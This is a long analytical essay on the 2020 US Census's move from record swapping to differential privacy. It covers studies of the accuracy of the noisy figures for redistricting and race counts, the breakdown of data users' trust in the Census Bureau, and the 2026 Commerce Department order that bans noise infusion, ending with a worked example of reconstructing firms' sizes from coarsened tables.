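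The errors also followed a pattern. Precincts with a mix of white and non-white residents tended to lose people, while those dominated by one race lost fewer or gained some. Moderately Democratic precincts tended to lose people and high-turnout precincts tended to gain them, typically 5 to 15 per precinct. The precincts' characteristics explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in the errors, so most of it was haphazard. When a mapmaker combines precincts, haphazard errors largely cancel, but errors that follow race or party add up if neighboring precincts are similar.

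Kenny and colleagues suspected that the racial pattern came partly from the Bureau's accuracy target, which concerned the largest racial group in each area. Post-processing may also have contributed by raising zero counts, which are more common in areas with only one racial group.

For the East Ramapo school district in New York, the team estimated voters' races from their names and addresses and drew 10,000 maps of electoral districts. According to the 2010 data, 6,774 of the maps had two districts in which most registered voters were Black or Hispanic. With the ε = 12.2 file, 56% of those maps appeared to have only one such district. The noisy data never showed more of these districts than the 2010 data did.

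### The replies

Alabama, which was suing the Commerce Department over the new system, submitted the working paper behind this study to the court. Sam Wang and Ari Goldbloom-Helzner of Princeton University criticised the paper in a comment attached to the US Department of Commerce's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Supplement Thomas Bryan's Supplemental Report* (2021). They drew 10,000 maps of Alabama's state House districts and measured each map with both datasets. Switching datasets changed the largest deviation from equal population by only a fraction of a percentage point, and courts generally allow such districts to deviate by up to 5%. In districts where Black residents made up 50.0% to 50.5% of the voting-age population, that share never changed by more than 0.2 percentage points.

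The two sets of results are compatible, because an error of 0.3% exceeds a limit of 0.1% but hardly matters under a limit of 5%. The disagreement is about which limit is reasonable. Wang and Goldbloom-Helzner pointed out that in 2012 the Supreme Court accepted a variation of 0.79% between congressional districts because the state had a legitimate reason for it. They also noted that the 2010 Census had missed 2.1% of the Black population, far more than the noise would change the count. Their argument shows that one-person precision was never realistic, but not that courts would stop demanding it.

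They also objected to counting districts above and below 50%, since a district that is 49.9% Black votes much like one that is 50.1% Black. They expected about as many districts to cross the line upwards as downwards. This is a good reason not to read much into any single change in East Ramapo, but it doesn't explain why all the changes there went in the same direction.

Their last objection was that the published 2010 data were not *ground truth*, meaning data an evaluator can treat as correct. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022), in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, answered that the Bureau's swapping had left population totals exact. That is a strong defence of the Pennsylvania result. For the racial results, they argued instead that they were comparing an old policy with a new one, which requires no ground truth. Such a comparison can show that the choice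 of method changes the outcome, but not which method is closer to the truth. They also conceded that some of the working paper's language had been "too strong".

Cohen, Duchin and colleagues reached more reassuring conclusions. They rebuilt person-level records for Texas from the published 2010 tables and ran an early version of TopDown on them many times, with privacy budgets (ε) of only 0.25 to 2 for the geographic levels below the nation. In Dallas County districts of about 13,000 people, the errors at ε = 1 were in the low hundreds, or roughly 1% to 2%. In compact districts, the errors cancelled less than the researchers had expected, because post-processing tends to move the counts for neighbouring areas in the same direction.

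They also tested a method that lawyers use in cases under the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Ballots are secret, so experts plot each precinct's share of Hispanic residents, for example, against its vote for a candidate, and fit a line. A steep line suggests that racial groups vote differently. The noise flattened the line, which could weaken a valid claim. Most of the flattening came from tiny precincts, where a few extra people can change the percentages a lot. When the team dropped those precincts or weighted each one by its votes, the flattening almost disappeared.

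The rebuilt Texas records carried over any distortion from swapping, so this study also lacked ground truth for race. But it used much smaller privacy budgets than the Bureau's final one, which makes its reassuring results more convincing. MGGG, Duchin's redistricting research group, later said that changes to the system had made the discrepancies "substantially smaller".

The August file confirmed this. In the existing congressional districts that Kenny and colleagues studied, the gaps had ranged from 2,153 people too few to 2,164 too many at ε = 12.2. With the final settings, they ranged from 216 too few to 319 too many. The racial pattern in precincts shrank by about half but persisted. The Bureau had tuned the system for tracts and other units in its own hierarchy, and precinct boundaries often cut across these. Public criticism had therefore improved the data, but the remaining errors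 were too large for states that insist on district populations equal to within one person.

In practice, mapmakers ignored the noise. The 2022 reply reports no known redistricting case in that cycle in which anyone adjusted for it. A map whose districts had equal populations in the published figures therefore passed, and any real inequality caused by the noise went unnoticed.

### Does predicting someone's race count as a failure?

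Kenny and colleagues had also argued that the noise bought little privacy, because they could still predict people's race. They used a standard formula that combines a voter's name with the racial make-up of the voter's block:

probability of a race, given name and block ∝ (how common the name is in that race) × (that race's share of the block)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". They checked the predictions against the race that each of 5.8 million North Carolina voters had reported when registering. Predictions that used full names were wrong for 10.0% of voters with the 2010 tables and 9.9% with the ε = 12.2 file. Only the last factor in the formula comes from the demonstration file, so a little noise in it hardly changes the predictions.

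Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that differential privacy should allow this kind of prediction. The prediction depends on a general relationship between names, places and race, not on what the person told the census, and it changes if the person moves house. They regarded the result as evidence that the data were still fit for use.

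The 2022 reply accepted that accurate predictions do not violate differential privacy, but noted that the Bureau had adopted the system largely to keep people's race private. If policymakers care about how likely a stranger is to guess someone's race, the noise achieved little for most people. This is a fair point about the benefits, but an average over millions of voters is a poor measure of the effect on the people who most needed protection. In the Bureau's attack on the 2010 data, those were residents whose race differed from that of their neighbours, and predictions based on a block's racial make-up work badly for them.

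### The noisy measurements

Both critics and privacy experts wanted the *noisy measurements*, the figures before post-processing. The errors in these measurements average zero, and the Bureau publishes how widely they vary, so researchers can adjust for them as they do for sampling error in a survey. Post-processing replaces these simple errors with ones that depend on neighbouring places and on the rules that make the tables add up, and nobody has a general formula for the resulting errors.

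Releasing the noisy measurements would not use more of the privacy budget, because the guarantee already applies to them. But there was reason to worry about how people would use them, since a town that treated them as an alternative census would have been badly misled. They include negative populations, and their totals disagree. A block's total population has to be calculated from many noisy counts and is off by 39 people on average, while the median inhabited block has only 23 residents. The errors are especially large for Hispanic and multiracial residents.

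The Bureau initially refused to release the noisy measurements, and the dispute went to court in 2022 in *Phillips v. Census Bureau*. In April 2023 the Bureau published a set based on the 2010 records. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) used that set to measure errors against confidential counts that the researchers could not see.

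Let T be the confidential count for a place, N its noisy measurement and P the figure after post-processing. Then

P − N = (P − T) − (N − T)

The last term is the noise, which averages zero, so averaging P − N over thousands of places gives the average bias of the published figures without requiring T. The same calculation works for swapping, with the swapped figure in place of P.

Errors in opposite directions cancel in such an average, so the team also estimated their typical size. If P comes from a separate run of the system, its errors are independent of the noise in N, and the average of (P − N)² equals the average squared error of P plus the variance of the noise. The Bureau has published that variance, so it can be subtracted. For example, if the average of (P − N)² is 1,609 and the variance is 1,600, the average squared error is 9, and a typical error is about 3 people.

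The team had a separate run only by luck, because the Bureau had deleted the noisy measurements behind its August 2021 file and had to run the system again for the 2023 release. Even with that run, the team's estimates were imprecise because they came from subtracting one large number from another. In one set of 40 estimates for the new system, four average squared errors came out negative, which is impossible, and the team had to set them to zero.

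### Was the new system less accurate than swapping?

Swapping kept the 2010 totals exact, so the team could measure the new system's errors in total population directly. They compared these errors with the Bureau's estimates of its other errors.

| Source of error | Average error in a block's total population |
|---|---|
| Swapping | 0 |
| 2020 system, after post-processing | 4.9 people |
| Noisy measurements | 39.1 people |
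| Missing people or counting them wrongly | 5.5 people |
| Data entry, location and similar mistakes | 1.5 people |

For block totals, the new system was clearly less accurate than swapping. It added about as much error as the census already had from missing or miscounting people. The noise matters more in the smallest blocks because counting errors average 0.4 people in blocks with one to nine residents and 14.5 in blocks with more than 1,000, while the error from privacy protection is roughly the same in blocks of all sizes.

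The two methods were closer in accuracy on race. Both typically missed a racial group's count in a block by about 3 people, and their average biases were near zero at most geographic levels. In the largest towns and cities, swapping tended to overcount white residents and undercount Black, Hispanic and Asian residents, and the new system's bias was smaller. Critics who assumed that the data before 2020 were undistorted were therefore wrong about the race counts, though right about population totals.

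Some of the new system's bias persisted. It added about two or three people to small blocks and took a similar number from large ones, as one would expect from removing negative counts. It also undercounted racially mixed precincts by one to three people. When the system was run twice on the same data, the two runs' errors in total population for precincts and towns had a correlation of about 0.6, whereas purely random errors would have given a correlation near zero. If each place's error is a fixed amount plus noise that differs between runs, about 60% of the variation is fixed. Kenny and colleagues squared a correlation of 0.63 and reported 40%, but in this simple model the fixed share is the correlation itself.

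Swapping can also mislead. The Bureau has never released its swapping program, so Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census*, built a version from court papers, official documents and interviews. They used it to swap 2% or 10% of synthetic households in five states. On average, swapping made tracts look slightly more racially mixed. They had expected the opposite because the program picks out unusual households, but many of these stood out for their size and not their race, which partly explains the result. Swapping and differential privacy shifted the results of voting-rights regressions in opposite directions.

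The simulated swapping varied less from run to run than the new system did, which seems to conflict with the finding that the two produced similar errors for race. Kenny and colleagues used the Bureau's real swapped data, so their estimate is better evidence of how large the errors were. The simulation is more useful for showing how swapping distorts an analysis, although it depends on informed guesses about a secret procedure.

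### Who could measure which errors?

| Error | Who could measure it |
|---|---|
| The 2020 system's error in a block's total population, when run on 2010 data | Anyone, exactly |
| Either method's average error in race counts across many places | Anyone, approximately, from April 2023 |
| Either method's exact error in one town's race counts | Only the Bureau |
| The exact error from noise in one town's 2020 population | Only the Bureau |
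| The gap between one town's confidential count and its true population | Nobody |

The Bureau could measure more because it holds the confidential files. It published some summary measures of the new system's accuracy but, as far as Kenny and colleagues knew, none for swapping in any of the three censuses that used it. They asked for detailed error measures for both methods, but recognised that precise error figures for small places could also reveal confidential information about people, so the Bureau would face the same trade-off in deciding what to publish.

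Noisy measurements narrow the uncertainty for some individual places. A county's noisy total is usually within about four people of the confidential count, which is close enough to check the county's published figure. For a single block, the noise is usually too large for the check to be very useful.

The confidential file also contains errors. The Bureau estimates that the 2020 Census missed 3.3% of the Black population and 5% of the Hispanic population, but these estimates are for large groups, and nobody can say how many people it missed in a particular town. A mayor who thought the town's 2020 count was 50 people too low could not tell from the published figure alone how much of the gap came from noise and how much from residents the census missed.

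## Why did more openness bring less trust?

The Census Bureau told the public far more about its 2020 privacy method than about any earlier one. It published the computer code and several sets of trial data, held webinars and workshops, and asked for comments. Over the same years, its relations with many data users got worse. According to boyd and Sarathy, an ethnographer and a computer scientist, the openness contributed to this.

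### What users believed and what they learned

They argue that most users knew that the census misses some people and that the Bureau uses various methods to fill the gaps. But these users assumed that everyone who did respond appeared in the published tables exactly as they had answered. Users had little reason to doubt this, because they trusted the Bureau and the tables had worked well enough for their purposes.

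The Bureau had been altering records since 1990, and the new system made this visible. Its privacy specialists saw differential privacy as a better version of what they already did, but many users found out about the old and new alterations at the same time. The Bureau then defended the new method by pointing to errors caused by swapping, the older method. This made many users angrier, because the Bureau had long asked them to trust the figures that contained those errors.

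Users who tried to judge the new figures could not get the evidence they knew how to use. Demographers and planners usually check a new table against one they trust, but the trusted tables contained swapped records. Specialists in differential privacy wanted the noisy measurements, which the Bureau did not release until 2023. A group of them told a court that the threat to confidentiality was real, but they would not endorse a system they could not examine. Most privacy organisations also took no part in the dispute, so the Bureau had little support from its most likely defenders.

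The Bureau had contributed to this problem by trying to reassure people. It used post-processing to remove negative and fractional populations, both because its software needed whole, non-negative counts and because it expected such figures to upset users and judges. This made the errors much harder for the specialists to analyse.

Data & Society's *Balancing Data Utility and Confidentiality in the 2020 US Census* (2019) observed that many people with a stake in the census "simply do not know what to think". The Bureau's scientists expected users to appreciate the change once they understood how differential privacy worked, but most users wanted to know what it would do to the figures they relied on, which the published code did not show them. The Bureau responded with the demonstration files, which it regarded as drafts of an unfinished system. Users treated the files as a forecast of the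 damage and, as boyd and Sarathy put it, "did not see themselves as the government's debuggers".

In December 2019, users met at a workshop to compare what they had found in the first demonstration file. They identified real faults, including bias from post-processing, and the Bureau began reducing them, so openness did improve the data. Yet many participants left angry, and dozens expressed frustration or distrust to the two researchers.

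### The statistical imaginary

To explain why the reaction was so strong, boyd and Sarathy use the idea of a *statistical imaginary*, a shared picture of what official statistics are and what kind of government they make possible. Institutions sustain this picture by acting on it in public. In the American version, the census is an objective, neutral headcount and therefore a fair basis for dividing political power. The picture was never quite accurate. For example, when a household does not respond, the Bureau may infer who lives there and add those people to the count, a practice the Supreme Court accepted in *Utah v. Evans* (2002).

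Differential privacy requires somebody to choose how much error to add, which conflicts with the idea of the census as a headcount. The Bureau announced that choice but kept publishing tables that looked like a headcount. The result was an *epistemic disconnect*, a disagreement between the sides about what counts as knowing that a figure is good. More information could not settle the dispute, because each side judged the information by its own standards. The essay concludes that transparency strengthens trust only among people who share a way of interpreting what they are shown.

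The essay's account of how users reacted is based on what people said and did. Its claim that a national picture of the census broke down is harder to support, because the essay also says that most users of census data took no direct part in the dispute.

### How good is the evidence?

The essay draws on four years of fieldwork among people involved with the census, including 47 interviews about the privacy system, as well as court filings, news reports and more than a dozen public events. The researchers sent drafts to 54 people with different views and revised the text in response. They attribute an opinion to a group only when they have at least three examples of it and few or no counterexamples.

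This is good evidence that the opinions existed, but three examples cannot show how common they were. The essay does not explain how the researchers chose whom to interview. Sending drafts to participants helps check that the essay describes their views fairly, but people can recognise their views in an account that is wrong about what caused those views.

The researchers also had closer contact with the Bureau than with some of its critics. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *The 'Jenga Politics' Threatening the US Census*, boyd recalled that the head of the Bureau agreed to let her attend any meeting she wanted. Sarathy contributed to an open-source differential privacy project and was partly funded through an agreement with the Bureau. The essay discloses these ties, and it criticises the Bureau's communication and some of its design choices. When the government banned noise in 2026,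 boyd (2026), in *Today's Census News is a Big Deal*, called the decision "bad all around". None of this refutes their account, but it does mean that boyd and Sarathy have a stake in the argument.

### The critics' reply

The essay cites the redistricting study by Kenny and colleagues as an example of treating the published 2010 tables as the truth. Kenny and colleagues, who had not been interviewed, rejected that description in their reply. They argued that two policies can be compared without a ground truth, and gave the example of a school test whose question format changes. Researchers can measure whether the change helps some groups of students and hurts others, even if neither version perfectly measures how well prepared the students are.

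They also corrected the essay on two points. They had written their working paper for the Bureau's comment deadline, not for Alabama's lawsuit. And the privacy experts who rebutted it had objected to its treatment of statistical inference as a privacy failure, not to its choice of ground truth. The text of the rebuttal supports the second correction.

The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both accept that nobody has the true count, and both report that people who draw districts use whatever figures the Bureau publishes. But boyd and Sarathy argue that this practice undermines the claim to show what would happen "in practice", since a mapmaker works from one set of figures and does not compare it with another. Kenny and colleagues see it as the reason to make the comparison, because noise that nobody corrects for directly affects the districts. Their conclusion is more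 convincing, since a change in the data can alter which maps are lawful even if no mapmaker notices.

The essay and the reply disagree more deeply about whether the dispute would continue if everyone understood the figures the same way. The essay attributes the dispute to conflicting ideas of knowledge, while the reply attributes it to a trade-off between useful data and privacy. People can weigh that trade-off differently even when they agree on every number.

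The critics' predictions of voters' race illustrate the trade-off. Predictions based only on full names were wrong for 19.0% of North Carolina voters. Adding census data protected at ε = 19.61 cut the error rate to 10.2%. People can accept both numbers and still disagree about whether the more accurate predictions are a loss of privacy. Differential privacy and the critics' own measure of risk both use probabilities, so the critics have a point when they reject the essay's suggestion that opponents of the system prefer illusions to uncertainty.

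Their reply is weaker against the essay's claims about other users. Political scientists who run thousands of simulations are comfortable with statistical error, but a town planner who had never heard of swapping might still have reacted as the essay describes.

### Policy choices inside technical settings

Some of the most important choices were hard for outsiders to see. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (2024), Abdu, Chambers and colleagues used public documents to trace what changed when the Bureau replaced swapping with differential privacy. They argue that the new system turned questions about whose needs came first into technical settings. Public debate then concentrated on one setting, ε, and paid less attention to questions such as which figures would stay exact and what the law means by confidentiality.

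The National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments, asked the Bureau to keep state-level data for tribal areas exact, but the Bureau refused. Choosing invariants, the figures to be kept exact, meant deciding whose figures were too important to alter, and the Bureau exempted the state totals used to divide House seats but not the tribal data.

The refusal may have reduced the accuracy of the tribes' total population figures only slightly. The Bureau used a large share of the privacy budget to separate tribal areas from the rest of each state, which kept the noise in a state's tribal total to a standard deviation of only about one person. Figures for single reservations, and for groups within them, were less precise. The Bureau published the settings, but a tribal leader could have worked this out from them only with some knowledge of how budget shares translate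 into errors.

In a July 2022 letter, the National Congress complained that earlier consultations had been "at far too high literacy levels for a lay audience" and were therefore not meaningful. The Bureau needed technical language to get useful criticism from computer scientists, but this language shut out other experts. The Bureau also rarely made clear which parts of the design it could change. Abdu and colleagues conclude that communities need experts they already trust to interpret the documents and data files. This is plausible, but public documents cannot show whether such experts would have changed anyone's mind.

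### Four possible causes

An epistemic disconnect is one possible explanation, but there are three simpler ones: the data may really have become less useful, the Bureau may have consulted people too late, and partisans may have exploited the experts' doubts.

*Loss of usefulness.* Some early results were alarming. One of the experts who analysed the first test data reported in Social Science Space that the population of Kalawao County, Hawaii, had jumped from 90 to 716. The final system was far more accurate, but it still added errors to the total populations of blocks, so users lost the exact totals that swapping had preserved.

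For race counts, however, the final system's typical errors in blocks were about as large as those from swapping. Users had accepted errors of that size for decades without knowing about them. If they objected to similar errors in 2021, it was probably because the errors had become visible. This argument applies only to the later versions of the system, because the earlier ones were less accurate.

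The dispute began before anyone could measure the losses. Hundreds of users signed an early letter of protest, and responses to the Bureau's July 2018 request for comments insisted that users needed all of the data. The first demonstration file did not appear until October 2019, so the earliest objections must have come from fear of losses.

*Late consultation.* The July 2018 request gave people reason to be suspicious. In *Democracy's Data Infrastructure*, a 2021 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the historian Dan Bouk and boyd explain that the Bureau asked people which data they used without saying that it was planning a major change. A month later, the Bureau's chief scientist announced the new approach in a blog post that did not explain the loss of accuracy it would cause. The Bureau had in effect asked users to rank their needs before telling them that it might not meet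 them all.

The Leadership Conference (2025), a civil rights coalition, defends the process, pointing out that the Bureau held many public briefings and invited feedback before making final decisions. Both accounts can be true, because users had considerable influence over the settings but much less over whether to adopt differential privacy. This would explain why further meetings did little to calm people who opposed adopting it at all. But late consultation did not anger every critic. Kenny and colleagues called the rounds of feedback and revision "an exemplary policy making process".

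The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a precedent from the 1920s for the partisan use of doubt. The economist Walter Willcox and the engineer Edward Huntington disagreed about how to handle fractions when dividing House seats among the states. In a House of 435 members, their methods gave different results for six states. Politicians who disliked the proposed division used the disagreement to justify delay. Congress did not redistribute the seats for the rest of the decade, so slow-growing states kept seats they would otherwise have lost.

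Something similar happened in 2021, when a paid expert witness in Alabama's lawsuit told reporters that the inventors of differential privacy would consider the Bureau's ε pointless. Partisanship may have helped the dispute grow, but it is a poor explanation of its origin, because users had been protesting for more than two years before Alabama sued. The people raising concerns included academics and tribal representatives. Abdu and colleagues also found contradictory accusations, with some people calling the system a Trump administration plot and others a Democratic one.

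The political setting makes the causes of the distrust harder to separate. In March 2018, four months before the Bureau's request for comments, the Commerce Secretary announced plans to add a citizenship question to the census. Many civil rights groups and statisticians already feared political interference, and might have distrusted any major change the Bureau proposed that year.

### What would tell them apart?

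The four explanations predict different things, and researchers could test them.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Epistemic disconnect | Users trust two tables differently when the errors are the same size but come from different sources |
| Loss of usefulness | Distrust is concentrated among users of small-area figures, and falls as the errors shrink |
| Late consultation | Users who had a say in whether to adopt the method trust the same figures more than users who did not |
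| Partisan use of doubt | Distrust follows party lines and rises when politicians take up the issue |

A simple experiment could test the first prediction. Researchers would show data users the same table with the same stated margin of error, but tell some that the error came from swapping, some from added noise, and others from households the census had missed. If trust varied between the groups, the size of the error could not be the reason. None of the three main studies of the dispute includes a measurement like this or tracks the same users' trust over time.

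The existing evidence is only suggestive. In 2021 the Bureau greatly reduced the errors, yet in early 2022 boyd and Sarathy still saw no end to the controversy, so loss of accuracy probably wasn't the only cause. They also found that many users still trusted the old tables after learning about swapping, because the tables had always worked for them. These users lost more faith in the Bureau than in its earlier data. This suggests they judged figures by their experience of using them, which they couldn't yet have with a new method.

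The Bureau had used differential privacy in 2008 for OnTheMap, a tool for exploring employment data, and the essay describes no backlash against it. Nobody outside the Bureau had seen that data before, so users had no exact version to lose and no old assumptions to give up. The comparison is therefore consistent with both explanations for the distrust, the epistemic disconnect and the loss of usefulness.

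The dispute probably began with fear of losing data, made worse by the poorly explained 2018 request. It lasted because neither the Bureau's critics nor its potential allies could get the evidence they needed to judge the system.

### Did the public lose trust too?

Most Americans have never used federal statistics for study or work. In a survey of 4,536 adults between June and September 2025, only 23% had done so, and 42% were not familiar with the agencies that produce these statistics, according to the American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025). The survey compared all adults with frequent users, who use federal data at least once every three months.

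| View of federal statistics | All adults | Frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accurate: agree | 37% | 64% |
| Generally accurate: neither agree nor disagree | 47% | 23% |
| Generally accurate: disagree | 16% | 13% |
| Often biased: agree | 26% | 28% |

Frequent users are more trusting, even though data users led the revolt against the census system. The survey's 423 frequent users work with all kinds of federal data, and about half of those with jobs work for private companies. The revolt involved a much smaller group who depend on detailed census figures. People who distrust federal statistics may also be less likely to use them.

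Surveys of the wider public show weak trust, but they don't connect it to noise. The polling company SSRS (2026) found that 47% of adults tended to trust federal statistics in March 2026, down from 53% in June 2025. The American Statistical Association's estimates ranged from 48% to 51% between December 2025 and April 2026. The government banned noise in June 2026, and the Association's estimate that September was 51%, so trust did not clearly change. This is only weak evidence that noise mattered little to the public, because many people may not have heard of the ban and other events could have hidden its effect.

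Before the ban, more Americans considered the Census Bureau itself trustworthy than untrustworthy. In YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), a February survey, 38% of adult citizens called it trustworthy and 19% untrustworthy, while the rest chose neither or did not know. Fewer (30%) called the Bureau of Labor Statistics trustworthy and more (21%) called it untrustworthy, although it had no part in the dispute over census noise.

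These surveys included no questions about privacy methods and began years after the 2018 announcement, so they cannot show whether the new system changed public opinion. By 2026, data users also had other worries. Respondents in SSRS's *Voices from the Data Community 2026 Report* (2026) often attributed their difficulties to disrupted data tools and a lack of staff to help them, and many said that nothing could replace high-quality federal data.

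## How did the dispute lead to a ban on noise?

Opponents of the 2020 system first challenged it in court. Every challenge failed, and no judge decided whether the Bureau may lawfully add noise to census figures. The Commerce Department, the defendant in those cases, then imposed the ban itself, without a court ruling or an act of Congress.

### One suit too early, another too late

Alabama sued in March 2021, five months before the Bureau published the redistricting data. In June a three-judge federal court refused to block differential privacy. The final figures did not exist yet, so the harm Alabama predicted was speculative. The state dropped the case in September.

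The next challenge came in September 2025, when two Republican youth groups in Florida and their presidents asked a federal court to order a new 2020 Census report that did not use differential privacy or group-quarters imputation. The Bureau uses this imputation to estimate how many people live in a dormitory or nursing home when it has no count. Representative Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican, joined the suit in November.

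Stephen Miller, now President Trump's deputy chief of staff, created America First Legal, the law firm behind the case, according to Straight Arrow News' *GOP takes fight to overturn Florida's 2020 census to Supreme Court*. Jeffrey Wice, a redistricting expert at New York Law School, told iNFOnews in *Young Republicans challenge 2020 census results* that the suit was part of a strategy to keep the House under Republican control.

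The plaintiffs argued that the two methods had caused an undercount that deprived Florida of two House seats. The Bureau's follow-up survey suggested that the census had missed about 3.5% of the state's population. But noise cannot have deprived Florida of a seat, because the Bureau added none to the states' total populations.

In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* without examining that link. The plaintiffs had four years to sue. They filed 34 days late even on the most generous reading, which starts the four years when the Bureau released the redistricting data on August 12, 2021.

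The court allowed the plaintiffs to file a new complaint, and they did so two weeks later. It challenged "statistical methods" in general and imputation in particular, no longer singling out differential privacy, and asked for a recount that would reach an estimated 18.8 million missed people by direct contact. The Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2026) that imputation can increase a count but cannot cause an undercount.

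In July the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the case for good because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue and were still too late. They appealed to the Supreme Court. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice asked the justices to uphold the dismissal, and the Court listed the appeal for its conference of November 13, 2026. The appeal concerns imputation and the right to sue, so it will not settle whether noise is lawful.

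### What the order forbids

On June 4, 2026, while the second complaint was pending, the Commerce Secretary issued Department Administrative Order 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Department of Commerce, 2026). The order applies to all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis release. It sorts methods of protecting confidentiality into three ranked categories.

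| Category | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Rounding, grouping, ranges | Preferred for every product |
| Suppression | Withholding particular values | Last resort, if the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would ruin the statistic |
| Noise infusion | Adding random values to entries in a dataset | Banned for every product |

The order makes accurate and objective information a primary goal, but it cites no study or example of harm from noise. It also leaves the confidentiality laws in force, so the Bureau still has to keep readers from identifying anyone's answers, but now has fewer ways to do it.

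The order does not mention swapping or synthetic data (artificial records that a statistical model generates). The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, from August 2026, counts both as noise infusion. Michael Lachanski, a deputy director of the Bureau, explained why at a statisticians' conference that month, according to *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026). He said that swapping changes the values in protected records and that both the Bureau and academic researchers had long classified it as noise. The Bureau may still use synthetic data for tasks such as filling in missing answers, but not as the final protection for a published product.

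The ban therefore covers both the method that protected the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses and the one that replaced it. For the 2030 Census, the Bureau has to rely on the kinds of methods it used before 1990.

The boundary between coarsening and noise is less clear than it appears in the order. The Bureau still permits *probabilistic rounding* outside the 2030 Census, but only with approval for each product. For example, a publisher rounding 43 to a multiple of five could print 45 with 60% probability and 40 with 40% probability, which gives 43 on average. This changes the figure at random, as noise does, but the result looks like an ordinary rounded number.

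### The case for the ban

The Census Bureau wrote in its August explanation that differential privacy had led to concerns that noise made statistics "less accurate and less trustworthy". Many users did feel this way. George Cook, the acting director, told the conference that the order was a "fairly blunt statement" that the Bureau would publish "more or less what it's collected". The Bureau's leaders also argued that users can see coarsening and suppression and account for them.

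The argument about visibility has some force. A mayor who reads a count rounded to the nearest ten knows that the recorded count is within five of it, whereas a noisy count is only probably close. Rounded figures also fit the idea most users had of the census before 2018, that it was a headcount.

But rounded figures can be much less accurate when somebody adds them up. Suppose a thousand blocks have four residents each. Rounding each count to the nearest ten gives zero, so the blocks appear to be empty when they have 4,000 residents in total. With Laplace noise of scale 2 and no post-processing, the total would usually be within about 180 of 4,000. The Bureau could publish a separate total for the whole area, but a user who needed a different combination of blocks, such as a new voting district, would still have only the zeros.

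The Department has a stronger argument about who should decide. Michael Hawes of the Census Bureau, who chaired the conference session, said that finding the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "is inherently a policy decision". Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a nonprofit organisation, agreed and added that the Bureau's staff had long presented ε as a technical matter when it was a judgement about acceptable risk. The Bureau repeatedly raised the 2020 privacy budget to satisfy users, which supports this view. If the choice is political, the Commerce Secretary has a reasonable claim to make it.

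The order also goes beyond choosing a balance between accuracy and privacy by ruling out a whole class of methods, even where one of them would give more accurate figures for the same protection. An official who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to exclude such a method.

The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, objected to noise for a different reason. In an explainer on the 2020 Census, quoted in *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), it warned that even with a citizenship question on the form, "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" while the Bureau uses differential privacy. Taken literally, this is an objection to confidentiality itself. The Bureau knows what each person answered, and noise hides the answers only from readers of its tables. Title 13 already forbids tables that would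 reveal them.

The Center may have meant that noise would blur the number of citizens in each block, which would matter to a state that wanted to draw districts with equal numbers of citizens. That would be a real drawback, but coarsening and suppression would have it too.

### The critics

Cynthia Dwork, who helped invent differential privacy, published her objections in July 2026, and other leading computer scientists signed them. She argues that agencies turned to noise because users wanted more detail than the older methods could safely provide. Coarsening and suppression work well for national totals, but they failed for business and population data about small places. The Bureau has therefore used some form of noise in dozens of data releases over three decades, including its Quarterly Workforce Indicators since 2002.

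Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau chose differential privacy for the 2020 Census because, of the methods that stopped the reconstruction attack, it preserved the most useful data. The Bureau's tests of suppression and swapping on the 2010 data support this.

Dwork and Desfontaines are specialists in the banned method, but organisations that only use the data raised similar objections. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users (APDU) expects the order to reduce privacy, the amount of usable data, or both. It is most concerned about rural areas. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people, so the Bureau may struggle to publish some figures even for a whole county. School planners who need the number of children of each age might get only five-year or ten-year age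 groups. These are predictions, since the Bureau has not yet decided how much detail most products will lose.

APDU also reports that critics of the 2020 system are deeply concerned about the order. Officials who need the missing detail could apply to work with confidential records in secure research centres, but a small county may have no centre nearby and no staff to send.

### How coarse totals can expose a brewery

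Coarsening can also fail to protect confidentiality. Dwork shows this by extending economist Nathan Goldschlag's example about County Business Patterns, tables of how many people work in each industry in each place.

Goldschlag begins with a county that has one brewery. An exact count of the county's brewery workers would reveal how many people that firm employs, and the law forbids disclosing this. If there are two breweries, each owner can subtract their own staff from the total and learn the other's size. If there are more than two and the Bureau withholds the total to be safe, someone thinking of opening a brewery loses useful information about the market.

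Dwork's county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. To avoid publishing a figure about a single firm, the Bureau groups the firms in pairs. With invented numbers, and a total for the two publicly owned firms, the tables might look like this:

| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
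| Both firms in North Bend | 42 |
| Both firms in South Bend | 43 |
| Both breweries | 48 |
| Both bottlers | 37 |
| Both publicly owned firms | 55 |

The first four totals do not determine any firm's size. All four would stay the same if the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler each had one more worker and the other two firms each had one fewer.

The fifth total would change, though, and that lets a reader find the answer. Subtracting the bottlers' total from North Bend's total cancels out the North Bend bottler, which is in both. The difference is 42 − 37 = 5, so the North Bend brewery has five more workers than the South Bend bottler. Together they have 55, so the brewery has 30 and the bottler has 25. The other two firms must then have 12 and 18. A reader can therefore work out the exact size of all four firms, even though every published figure covers two.

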